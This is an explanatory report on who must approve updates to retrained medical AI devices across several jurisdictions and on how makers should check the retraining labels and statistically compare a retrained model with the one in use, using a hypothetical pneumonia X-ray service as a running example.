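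These powers don't include approving a new version. A radiologist who can overrule the software on one patient can't stop the maker from deploying a candidate model on its servers. The Act covers changes to the system elsewhere, including in Article 43(4) and in Article 17, which requires the maker's quality system to have procedures for managing modifications.

There is a reasonable argument the other way for systems that learn continuously while hospitals use them. Because these systems change during the period of use, monitoring their operation might have to include monitoring how they change. A maker could also choose human approval of each change as one of its oversight measures. The argument doesn't extend to a locked model, which the maker retrains and tests before anyone uses the new version.

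Article 14 concerns oversight during use and doesn't require a person to approve updates, but it can still affect whether an update is lawful. It requires that clinicians be able to interpret the output properly, and they couldn't if retraining shifted the scores so that 0.7 meant what 0.5 used to mean and the instructions didn't mention it. That change could also be a substantial modification if the initial assessment hadn't planned for it. A reviewer should therefore check the screens and instructions as well as the test results before an update is released.

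### What applies in the EU in December 2026

Makers of medical devices don't have to comply with Articles 14 and 15 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the date for high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Anything written about the joint guidance before the amendments came into force, including OpenRegulatory's explanation, may still give the 2027 date.

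The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections contain the classification rules, Articles 14 and 15, and the duties of makers and users. Article 43 is in section 5, so on a literal reading it already applies. In practice it does not yet affect medical devices, because none count as high-risk until the classification rules take effect.

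The Act's transitional provisions also exempt devices already on sale when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their makers later make significant changes to the design. From August 2028, releasing a retrained model may therefore bring an old device under those rules for the first time. Some makers might put off useful updates to avoid that.

The Omnibus made two other changes that could matter to device makers. It narrowed the definition of a "safety component", according to the European Parliament's summary. That probably won't exempt the pneumonia service, which is itself the regulated device, not a component of one. The Omnibus also allows limits on particular AI Act requirements where they overlap with those of other laws, including device law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission would have to set these limits through further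 legislation, known as delegated acts. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) notes that makers will still have to comply with both the AI Act and device law when the extra time runs out.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) could bring a larger change by revising the MDR and the related regulation on laboratory tests. Notified bodies would have to sort device changes into three tiers: those a manufacturer can make without reporting them, those it must report but can make without approval, and those that need approval first. Where appropriate, the notified body and the manufacturer could agree on a predetermined change control plan, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025).

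Even if the proposal became law, relief for manufacturers might come slowly. The new tiers would be in Annex VII, which sets requirements for notified bodies, not manufacturers. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) points out that each notified body would first have to rewrite its procedures, and often its contracts. The firm suggests that manufacturers could ask for the relaxed treatment themselves.

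The proposal would also move the device regulations to a different part of Annex I, the AI Act's list of related product laws. Most of the Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply directly to devices. Instead, the Commission would write equivalent requirements into device law, so Articles 14, 15 and 43(4) might never apply to the pneumonia service in their present form. Parliament and the Council must agree on the text before it takes effect.

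### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under 2002 rules based on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulations. In Great Britain, approved bodies do the work that notified bodies do in the EU, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees the system. A manufacturer must notify its approved body of a significant change and may need a new assessment.

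Lawyers and officials describe the present rule differently. Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026) states that software changes trigger an assessment of significance and require recertification, and that the law does not formally distinguish low-risk updates from changes that materially affect safety or performance. The NHS's *Improving or updating medical devices after deployment* distinguishes minor updates, such as bug fixes, from significant ones, such as replacing a user's input with an automatic decision. Retraining falls between these examples, so manufacturers must rely on European guidance that predates most diagnostic AI or ask their approved body case by case.

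The MHRA supports PCCPs, but they have no formal status in British law yet. Draft regulations published in May 2026 would give them one. According to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*, PCCPs would be optional, and the approved body would have to approve a plan before the maker made any changes under it. DAC Beachcroft says the regulations are proposed for adoption in December 2026 and expected to take effect in June 2027, followed by a transition period of three years for general devices and five years for laboratory tests.

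The draft provisions cover only products that an approved body oversees. They exclude Class I devices, whose makers declare compliance themselves, and general laboratory tests. No outside body approves updates to those products, so a plan would not spare the maker an approval step, and the maker's own review would remain the only one.

British law on updates may matter less than it appears. More than 90% of devices reach the British market mainly through the EU's CE mark, according to DAC Beachcroft. An EU notified body approves significant changes to a CE-marked model. In October 2026 the MHRA proposed to indefinitely recognise devices that comply with the current EU regulations, though this still needs legislation, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices*.

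The draft would also create a route for devices authorised in the United States, Canada or Australia. A PCCP from one of those countries wouldn't automatically apply in Great Britain. For software, the approved body would check whether the plan was appropriate for Great Britain and whether differences between the countries could harm safety or efficacy, according to the MHRA's *Questionnaire on the Impacts of The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026). For example, a plan tested only on American patients might need more evidence.

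### What the AI Airlock found

The MHRA has tried out change plans on real products in the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where makers and officials work through the rules together. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products, chosen from 51 applications. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) draws on the makers' own case studies and on expert workshops, so it is good evidence of where the rules are unclear. However, the Airlock did not measure whether a plan or a reviewer would stop a harmful update.

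One case closely resembled the pneumonia example. The maker of PANProfiler Colorectal, which analyses microscope slides for signs of cancer, compared version 1.0 with version 1.1, for which it had refined the dataset and optimised the model. Performance improved, while the intended purpose, clinical claim, decision logic and risk class stayed the same. The maker concluded that existing rules could in principle cover such an update, but British guidance doesn't make clear when an improvement becomes a significant change. In the United States, it would probably need a PCCP or a new submission.

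The Airlock's most useful finding for reviewers is that the type of technical change doesn't determine how significant it is. DeepX AI, which helps decide which skin lesions need urgent attention, explored whether a plan could gradually reduce how often a clinician has to confirm its results. This could change the risk to patients even if the model's weights stayed the same, in which case a review that compared only the old and new models would find no difference.

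The most detailed plan was for NHS Safe Summarisation, a tool that uses a large language model to summarise patient records. It covered changes to prompts, reference data, monitoring and the underlying model. Each type of change had a trigger, required evidence and a human sign-off, and a change that missed its thresholds could not go ahead. The thresholds used the same measures that staff would monitor after release, such as the rate of invented content. Under this approach, the pneumonia service would approve each candidate on the same measures of sensitivity and false alarms that the hospitals later track.

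Experts who discussed the plan at a workshop in February 2026 were less comfortable with part of it. They thought that small changes to prompts could fit in a PCCP, but that switching to another version of the underlying model would usually fall outside one. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, which is not a statement of MHRA policy, records several other views on retraining:

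- Adding training data from a population that the maker has already validated might not be significant, but adding data to support a new population generally would be.
- Extending a tool from adults to children would probably need reassessment.
- A maker shouldn't use a PCCP for a change whose effects it can't monitor.
- Several small updates could together amount to a significant change, so a plan should define when their combined effect needs reassessment.

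The experts did not settle whether a fall in performance could trigger retraining under a PCCP without a new submission. They noted that PCCPs are not generally meant for responding to device failures. A maker whose plan lists "measured drift" as a trigger would need to know when drift counts as failure, and British guidance doesn't yet specify this. The MHRA programme report recommends statutory PCCP provisions, with guidance on triggers, acceptance criteria, version control and rollback. It also recommends guidance on how to show that human oversight is meaningful and detect when it is becoming less effective.

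A separate National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare reported in September 2026. It found that current approaches were designed for more static products that regulators could assess at one point in time, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It recommended staged authorisations for new models, nicknamed "L-plates" after the signs on learner drivers' cars, according to the UK government's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. If the MHRA applied this to retrained models, a new version might go to a few hospitals under close monitoring before the rest received it.

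The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). This doesn't change what makers must do today. The MHRA has opened applications for a third phase of the Airlock, which focuses on monitoring devices after their release.

### Canada, Japan, China and South Korea

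Canada's rule depends on the device's class. Under the Medical Devices Regulations, the maker of a Class III or IV device needs a licence amendment from Health Canada before it makes a significant change. The maker of a Class II device needs one to change the conditions, purposes or uses of the device, but a significant change does not by itself require one. The maker could therefore retrain a Class II model for the same purpose without prior approval. Health Canada also accepts predetermined change control plans (PCCPs).

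Japan has had a statutory scheme for planned changes since 2020, two years before Congress passed section 515C. Once the authorities confirm a maker's change plan, the maker notifies them of each planned change instead of applying for approval again. By contrast, an American maker with a PCCP may keep the evidence on file without notifying the regulator.

In China, under the National Medical Products Administration's 2022 guideline on AI devices, retraining on new data is a major update, which needs the regulator's approval, if test results differ from those of the registered version by a statistically significant amount. This criterion is easier to apply than a judgement about what "could significantly affect" safety, but the result depends on the size of the test set. A rise in sensitivity from 90% to 93% would not be statistically significant with 100 sick patients in the test set, but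 it would be with 1,000. The MHRA programme report warns against confusing statistical significance with clinical importance, because a detectable change may not matter clinically, and a clinically important one may be too small to detect in a small test.

South Korea has regulated digital medical devices under a separate law, the Digital Medical Products Act, since January 2025. Under the usual division of responsibility, the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety approves significant changes and makers manage lesser ones.

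### Five principles shared by the US, Canada and the UK

In October 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA agreed on five guiding principles for change plans, set out in the MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*. A PCCP should be:

1. Focused and bounded. It describes specific changes that keep the device within its intended use, and how the maker will test them and stop or withdraw any that fail.
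2. Risk-based. The maker manages the risk of each change and of all the changes together.
3. Evidence-based. The maker shows that benefits outweigh risks throughout the device's life, using measures that make scientific and clinical sense.
4. Transparent. Users and patients receive clear information about the planned changes, their testing and the device's performance.
5. Written from a lifecycle perspective. The plan fits with the maker's quality system, risk management and monitoring from design to retirement.

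The principles are not law, and they leave each regulator to decide which changes a plan may cover. None of them is about who approves an individual update.

### One retraining update in each jurisdiction

Suppose the maker retrains the pneumonia model on new cases from the same kinds of patients and scanners. Sensitivity rises from 90% to 93%, specificity stays at 90%, and the intended purpose doesn't change. In every jurisdiction, the maker has to approve the update under its own quality system. The table shows who else must approve it before release.

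| Jurisdiction and situation | Who must approve the update, besides the maker |
|---|---|
| United States, no PCCP | The FDA, because better performance can be a significant effect |
| United States, change within an authorised PCCP | Nobody, if the maker follows the plan |
| EU, December 2026 | The notified body, if the MDR or its own procedures require approval; for a change it assessed in advance, it may accept the joint guidance and waive this |
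| EU, from August 2028 under the present AI Act | The notified body, if the change is significant under the MDR or substantial under the AI Act; nobody, under the joint guidance, if the initial assessment covered it |
| Great Britain, device with a UK certificate | The approved body, if the change is significant |
| Great Britain, same device under the draft regulations | Nobody, if the change is within a plan that the approved body has approved |
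| Great Britain, CE-marked device | The EU notified body, on the same terms as in the EU |
| Canada, Class II | Nobody |
| Canada, Class III or IV | Health Canada, if the change is significant and no authorised PCCP covers it |
| Japan | The authority that approved the device; with a confirmed change plan, the maker files a notification instead |
| China | The National Medical Products Administration, if the difference in test results is statistically significant |
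| South Korea | The Ministry of Food and Drug Safety, if the change is significant |

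## Checking the data the model is retrained on

The maker's reviewer should check the data before looking at any score, because errors in the reference diagnoses, or labels, distort sensitivity, specificity and AUROC alike. The reviewer has four questions to settle:

1. Where did the new cases come from? The reviewer needs counts by hospital, month and scanner, and needs to know whether the maker took every case in a period or chose among them.
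2. Who or what supplied each diagnosis? It could be a radiologist, software that reads reports, or a later test such as a CT scan. If it was a radiologist, the reviewer also needs to know whether that person had seen the device's result.
3. Which patients are missing? Some hospitals don't share images, and some patients never return for follow-up. The maker may also drop blurred images, which makes the model look better than it will be in a hospital that produces many of them.
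4. Did the labelling method change? If radiologists labelled the old cases and software labelled the new ones, a difference in scores could come from the labels alone.

A PCCP should cover most of these points, but it describes the maker's plans, so the reviewer still has to find out what the maker did.

### How the device's errors become labels

Suppose the pneumonia model flags a healthy patient's radiograph because of a harmless shadow. The radiologist sees the flag and writes "probable pneumonia". The maker's software later uses that report to label the image as pneumonia in the training set, and the next model learns to flag similar shadows with more confidence. Missed cases can spread in the same way. If the model doesn't flag a faint pneumonia and the radiologist also overlooks it, the image enters the training set as healthy.

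Adam, Chang and colleagues drew attention to this kind of feedback loop in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), then simulated it in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), using about 31,000 records from a Boston intensive care unit. They trained models on data from 1996 to 1998 to predict death within 48 hours, then retrained them every year and tested each version on the next year's patients. They assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm came true because doctors moved the patient to palliative care and the patient died. The models got worse with repeated updates, but their scores against the recorded outcomes could look stable or even improve.

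Some of the maker's choices affected how fast this happened. A threshold tuned for the best immediate score produced false alarms for 19% of survivors, and one with a 9% false-alarm rate did better in the long run. Larger networks deteriorated faster because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. Frequent updates did extra harm only when the maker discarded old data. Shadow running, in which a candidate model processes live cases without showing clinicians its results, can't reveal the loop because clinicians can't act on results they don't see.

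The experiments also give a reason to have people check labels. Adam and colleagues tried three automatic methods of finding wrong labels in two non-medical datasets, and in one dataset none of the methods did better than chance. In the hospital data, correcting a random half of the errors protected the model better than choosing a threshold that produced half as many errors.

Real clinicians overrule many false alarms, so a real loop should be weaker than the simulated one. A reviewer can still estimate the worst case. If the false alarm rate is γ and the records show N healthy patients, up to γN/(1 − γ) other healthy patients may have a false diagnosis. For the pneumonia service, with a rate of 10% and 810 patients recorded as healthy, that is up to 90 patients (0.1 × 810 / 0.9).

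### How a worse model can get a better score

In the earlier test set of 1,000 radiographs, the model in use flags 90 of the 100 patients with pneumonia and 90 of the 900 without it. This time the labels come from radiologists who saw the model's flags. They confirm the 90 correct flags but also record pneumonia in 30 of the 90 false alarms. For simplicity, the example assumes that they overlook all ten cases the model missed. The records therefore list 120 patients with pneumonia and 880 without.

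The maker has two candidate models. Candidate A, trained on labels of this kind, flags all 30 of the healthy patients with a false diagnosis and none of the 10 overlooked patients. Candidate B, trained on independent diagnoses, flags only 10 of those 30 but finds 8 of the 10 overlooked patients.

| | Model in use | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged, of 100 | 90 | 85 | 95 |
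| Healthy patients flagged, of 900 | 90 | 90 | 72 |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 85% | 95% |
| True specificity | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| Sensitivity against recorded labels | 100% | 96% | 81% |
| Specificity against recorded labels | 93% | 93% | 92% |

Suppose the plan requires at least 92% sensitivity and 88% specificity. A passes and B fails when measured against the recorded labels, although A misses three times as many sick patients as B. B is marked wrong both for finding sick patients the radiologists overlooked and for not repeating the radiologists' false alarms.

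The current model's 100% sensitivity should make the reviewer suspicious, because it means nobody recorded any case the model missed. Re-reading only the cases where the current model disagrees with the label wouldn't catch any of the 40 wrong labels, because they all agree with it.

### When treatment removes the outcome

Correct predictions can also bias the labels. Suppose a model predicts that an intensive care patient is likely to die, so doctors treat the patient sooner and the patient survives. The record now links dangerous test results with survival, and a model retrained on many such records will underestimate the danger. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, showed that for this reason, replacing a risk score that already guides treatment can lead to poor calibration.

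Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the effect with data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In one experiment they split intensive care records into ten periods and after each period retrained a model that predicts death. They assumed that 5% of the model's correct warnings prevented a death. They also changed the outcome to death for up to 1% of the patients it had correctly rated low-risk, to represent patients neglected by staff because of the model. After one retraining the AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 without these effects. With sensitivity held at 90%, 73 of every 100 survivors would have had a false alarm, instead of 56.

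The published version of the study, which appeared in a medical journal in 2023, reported that the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). A new model for predicting death also lost 8% to 15% if hospitals were already using another model to predict kidney injury, which can lead to death. A reviewer therefore needs to ask which other AI products the hospitals were using when they collected the data.

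Later evidence from a working hospital suggests smaller losses. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration in ward patients at a Toronto hospital since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and checked records for 100 consecutive alerts, then based retraining simulations on the results. In the setting closest to what they observed, about 10% of correct alerts prevented the outcome, twice the rate in the earlier simulation. Even so, they put the loss at any one retraining below 2% of AUC, though losses added up over time. The damage evidently depends heavily on the model and on what the simulation assumes, so a maker can't assume that either study's figure applies to its own model.

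Vaid and colleagues consider diagnostic models immune to this effect, because treatment can't change a diagnosis that already existed. This reasoning applies to the pneumonia service only if its labels describe the patient at the time of the X-ray. If the maker uses a later laboratory culture as the label, early antibiotics may already have cleared the bacteria, and a correct flag would then be counted as a false alarm.

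When a model predicts future events, treated patients distort its testing as well as its training. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, proved that including these patients without correction can make the worse of two models score higher. A correct warning can count as an error if treatment then prevents the event. Testing on the control group of a randomised trial avoids this, because that group shows what happens without the intervention. But trials are expensive, and using the control group alone wastes the rest of the data. The proposed method reweights the treated patients so that the maker can use both groups. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, recommend trial designs that also help to assess later versions of the model.

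### Labels from software

AI now drafts some clinical reports. If nobody corrects a draft, the device's output directly becomes a training label. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a report generator on 9,781 chest X-rays, then trained each new generation on real X-rays paired only with reports that the previous generation had written. Over four generations, the rate of false reassurance (reports of "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality) rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Average report length barely changed, but the vocabulary shrank from 8,186 words to 94.

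This was an extreme test, because no new human-written reports entered the loop. In related experiments, generating more synthetic data didn't prevent the damage, but mixing in real data reduced it, and filtering out poor synthetic examples helped further.

Software that extracts labels from human reports carries a milder version of the same risk. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports to monitor imaging AI, and cautions that these labels may be wrong. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with AI judges, which grade another system's output. If a maker trains a model on these grades, training can favour errors that the judge misses, so each model update made this way needs an independent clinical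 test. The pneumonia service would have this problem if the same program labelled both its training and test sets, because the test would mark the model correct for repeating the program's mistakes.

### Patients nobody tested

Many datasets count untested patients as healthy. Suppose two groups each include 100 people with a disease, and doctors test 90 of them in one group and 60 in the other. The disease will look less common in the second group, and a model trained on the records may underestimate the risk there. Doctors who rely on the model may then test that group even less.

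Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, analysed how undertesting some groups of patients can bias the labels a model learns from. They point to sepsis models whose labels depend on laboratory tests, and to earlier findings of lower colon cancer screening rates among Black patients. They found that undertesting one group didn't create a performance gap when the groups had the same characteristics and the same risk for given characteristics, though they think such similarity is unlikely in practice. If untested patients are left out of the training data, the model may suit only the kind of patient doctors usually test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) notes that training on tested patients alone could in principle recover the true risks but may not correct the bias in the labels.

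A diagnostic device can also influence who gets tested. If hospitals order CT scans mainly for patients whom the pneumonia service flags, the scans will reveal many of its false alarms but few of its misses. The reviewer should check what share of flagged and unflagged patients had a confirming test, and whether those shares differ between patient groups.

### New codes, new scanners and altered records

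A training set that spans a change of guideline or coding system may contain two definitions of the disease. Comparing the share of positive cases before and after the change can reveal this. New scanners cause a different problem if hospitals use them mainly for certain patients. For example, if portable machines go to the sickest patients, the model may learn to recognise the machine instead of signs of pneumonia.

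Inputs can also reveal a diagnosis that doctors already suspect. The commercial sepsis model that Hellmeier and colleagues discuss appears to have used orders for antimicrobial drugs in its score. Doctors place those orders when they already suspect an infection, so the model could appear accurate by reflecting their suspicion, and its alerts would often come too late to be useful.

Some records arrive incomplete or corrupted, and someone could deliberately alter others. The FDA asks makers what would prevent or detect the malicious addition or deletion of data. The maker can limit who may edit the dataset, log every edit, and compare the number of cases with each hospital's own count. It can also compute and store a checksum for each file. This is a short code that will almost certainly change if the file's contents do. A matching checksum indicates that the file hasn't changed since then,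 but the original may still have been wrong, so the reviewer should also look for duplicated cases and sudden jumps in one diagnosis at one hospital.

### Safeguards and their costs

Independent labels are the most direct protection. Radiologists read the images without seeing the device's output or the original report, and a later diagnostic test, where one exists, settles doubtful cases. At two minutes an image, three radiologists would need 100 hours between them to label the 1,000 test images, and 10,000 hours to label a training set of 100,000. A maker might reasonably pay for the test labels but not the training labels. The training labels could still be contaminated, but the test would reveal the harm, and Candidate A would score 85%. Hellmeier and colleagues consider repeated retraining viable only if makers can obtain labels with reasonable effort, "ideally automatically". That is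 a fair commercial point, but the device may have influenced the routine reports from which software takes labels.

Hospitals can also ask clinicians to record an opinion before they see the device's result and again afterwards. Adam and colleagues recommend doing this for a random fraction of patients, because doing it for everyone would disrupt care. The first opinion can provide a training label less influenced by the device, and the difference between the two opinions shows how much the device influences its users. Recording both takes extra time and would be hard to arrange for software that moves urgent images up the queue.

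Provenance records show where each case and label came from. For the pneumonia service, they should include the hospital, scanner, date, device version, who or what assigned the label, and whether that person had seen the device's result. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes tagging records that AI has influenced and pausing retraining when they exceed a set limit. The limit would have to be low enough to stop errors from building up without blocking useful updates. Hospital systems may not supply the necessary information, and clinicians may see the tags as surveillance. The paper reports no known use of the design by a hospital or device maker.

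Leaving flagged patients out of the new training data takes fewer resources. Adam and colleagues found that it worked best of the methods they compared on the hospital data, and Colacci and colleagues found that removing only flagged patients without the predicted outcome may help. In simulations by Vaid and colleagues, however, neither removing patients whose care the model had influenced nor marking them in the data fully restored performance. For the pneumonia service, leaving out every flagged patient would remove 90 of every 100 sick patients from the new data.

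Auditing a random sample takes less work than relabelling everything, but it can miss rare errors. In the example above, 30 of the 120 recorded cases of pneumonia are false, so an independent reading of 20 of them would find five errors on average. Only 10 of the 880 patients recorded as healthy have pneumonia, and a random audit of 100 of those records would miss all ten about 30% of the time. The reviewer should sample the two groups separately and take many more cases from the patients recorded as healthy.

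## Comparing the retrained model with the one in use

Once the maker has reliable labels, it can run the retrained model and the model in use on the same test cases. An earlier result for the model in use is not enough, because the earlier cases may have been harder. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, give an example in which a model scores 0.6 on one test set and its retrained successor scores 0.8 on the next. If the old model also scores 0.8 on the newer set, retraining did not improve the score and the newer cases were easier.

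Burgon and colleagues, who work at the FDA, propose three measures:

- Learning is the new model's score minus the old model's score, both on the new test set.
- Potential is how far the old model's score falls between the old test set and the new one. A large fall suggests that the patients have changed.
- Retention is a weighted average of the new model's scores on earlier test sets, with recent sets counting for more.

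The measures were tested on X-ray classifiers under simulated changes in the patient population. In one experiment, the model scored highest on the test set that was easiest for its predecessor, so the score alone would have overstated the benefit of retraining. Retention matters if hospitals still treat the kinds of patient they saw before the population changed. The pneumothorax models that improved at a new site and got worse at the original one would have shown high learning and low retention.

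### Setting the threshold before the test

Updates to commercial software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis have shifted its scores enough to make the old threshold unsuitable. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions*, ran two versions of one product on X-rays from the same 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had a positive laboratory test.

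| Version and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Older version, 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% |
| Newer version, 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% |
| Newer version, 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% |

With the threshold unchanged, the newer version found 17 more cases and raised 553 more false alarms. When the researchers reset the threshold to match the older version's sensitivity, the two versions no longer differed significantly, even though AUROC had risen from 0.76 to 0.78. Most of the improvement was at thresholds that screening programmes wouldn't normally use. The specificities would probably be higher in ordinary screening, because the test set contained few people with normal X-rays.

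Keeping the same threshold after an update can also cause missed cases. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, compared three successive versions of another product on people screened in rural South Africa. The AUROCs were 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80, but at a threshold of 40 the versions would have missed 20, 11 and 33 of the 99 confirmed cases. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products* recommends evaluating each new version as if it were a new product.

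The maker should choose the retrained model's threshold on the tuning data and fix it before using the test set. If hospitals set their own thresholds, as tuberculosis programmes do, a test at the maker's default threshold doesn't show how the model will perform at theirs.

### A paired test on 2,000 sick patients

Suppose the test set for the pneumonia service includes 2,000 patients with pneumonia. The current model finds 1,800 of them. The retrained model finds 80 patients whom the current model missed, and misses 60 whom the current model found.

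| | Candidate finds | Candidate misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model finds | 1,740 | 60 | 1,800 |
| Old model misses | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 1,820 | 180 | 2,000 |

Sensitivity rises from 90% to 91%. Both models find 1,740 of the sick patients and both miss 120, so the difference comes entirely from the 140 on whom they disagree. If g is the number gained, l the number lost and n the number of sick patients, the difference is (g − l)/n and its standard error is √(g + l − (g − l)²/n)/n. Here the difference is 1 percentage point and the standard error is √139.8/2,000, or about 0.59 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.2 to 2.2 points.

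If the maker had tested the two models on separate groups of 2,000 sick patients, the interval would have run from about −0.8 to 2.8. A paired test is more precise because both models tend to miss the same patients. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives the variance of the difference as the sum of the two models' variances minus twice their covariance. A test report that gives only each model's sensitivity and confidence interval doesn't show this covariance, so the reviewer should ask how many detections the retrained model gained and how many it lost.

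Running both models on the same cases can also reduce the labelling needed. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) proposes running them on unlabelled cases and asking people to label only a sample of those on which the models disagree. In replayed data, audits that needed labels used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when people labelled cases at random. If the models disagree on few enough cases, the method needs no labels, because two models that disagree on 1% of images can't differ in accuracy by more than 1 percentage point.

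Sensitivity could fall by more than that limit. If 10% of patients have pneumonia and every disagreement is among them, a 1% disagreement rate could mean a 10-point loss of sensitivity. The method's main guarantees also don't cover calibration, since scores can change while the flags stay the same.

### What a non-inferiority margin allows

The maker can test whether the candidate is better (superiority) or whether it isn't worse by more than a set margin (non-inferiority). A candidate is superior if the whole confidence interval for the difference is above zero, and non-inferior if the whole interval is above minus the margin. In the example, the interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2 and the margin is 2 points, so the candidate is non-inferior but not superior.

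With a 90% interval instead, the lower limit for the same result is just above zero, so the candidate would count as superior. The test plan must therefore fix the confidence level as well as the margin. It may also set a minimum sensitivity. The plan described earlier required at least 92%, so this candidate would fail at 91% despite being non-inferior.

Someone also has to justify the margin clinically. The pneumonia service sees about 600 sick patients a day, so a 2-point margin allows up to 12 more missed cases a day. That may be reasonable if the update brings a large benefit, such as far fewer false alarms or support for a scanner that half the hospitals now use. It is hard to defend for routine retraining with no other benefit, particularly because small losses can build up over several updates. The maker needs a similar test for specificity, using patients without pneumonia, and the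 candidate should pass both tests.

A common mistake is to approve a candidate because the test found no statistically significant harm. A small or noisy test rarely finds significant harm, so this rule is easiest to pass when the evidence is worst. Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate tested on 32 subgroups of 512 cases each. It improved results in 31 subgroups, but in the other its true loss was slightly larger than the allowed margin. A rule that blocked only statistically significant harm released the candidate in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a rule that required non-inferiority in every subgroup. The second rule stayed below its 5% target for wrong releases even though harm so close to the margin is unusually hard to detect.

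### Subgroups that are too small to test

Suppose 100 of the 2,000 sick patients had their X-rays taken on portable machines. In this group, the candidate detects 2 patients that the current model misses but misses 8 that the current model detects, so sensitivity falls by 6 points. The 95% interval runs from about −12 to 0 points. Because the interval just reaches zero, the difference could truthfully be reported as not significant, but the true loss could be as large as 12 points. The candidate fails a 2-point margin in this subgroup, although it passes overall.

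A larger subgroup would give a clearer answer. The table shows roughly how many sick patients the maker needs for an 80% chance of demonstrating non-inferiority with a 95% interval. It assumes that the two models are equally sensitive and disagree on 7% of sick patients, as in the full test set.

| Non-inferiority margin | Sick patients needed in the subgroup |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 5,500 |
| 2 points | 1,400 |
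| 5 points | 220 |

Real test sets often fall far short of these numbers. Codlin and colleagues divided their 2,708 people by age, sex and history of tuberculosis. Among older men with a history of the disease, AUROC rose significantly, from 0.63 with the old version to 0.72 with the new one. Among younger women with such a history, it fell from 0.90 to 0.81, but that group had 54 people and only three cases, and the new version's interval ran from 0.51, which is barely better than chance, to 1.00, which is perfect.

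Adding subgroups makes it harder for a good candidate to pass. If a plan requires non-inferiority in ten independent subgroups, and a safe candidate has an 80% chance of passing in each, it has only about an 11% chance of passing in all ten. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried their method on a public collection of handwritten digits. They had too little data to demonstrate non-inferiority, so the procedure kept the old model every time, even when the new one had better average accuracy. Applied strictly to many small groups, the rule could leave an outdated model in use for years.

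The maker can avoid some of this by collecting more test cases from small but important groups. It can also set a wider margin for them in advance, if clinicians agree that the possible loss is tolerable. If the result for a group is still unclear, the maker may be able to keep the old model for that group and release the new one for everyone else, provided its authorisation allows two versions. In the example, the portable machines could stay on the old model while the maker collected more images from them.

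### Choosing among several candidates

These calculations assume that the maker tests one candidate. If it tests a hundred and releases one that passes, some harmful candidates will probably pass by luck. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, all 100 candidates were slightly too harmful to release. Testing each at the usual 5% level led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials, and correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The simulated candidates were independent of one another. Real retrained versions share many errors, so testing many of them should increase the risk of a harmful release by less.

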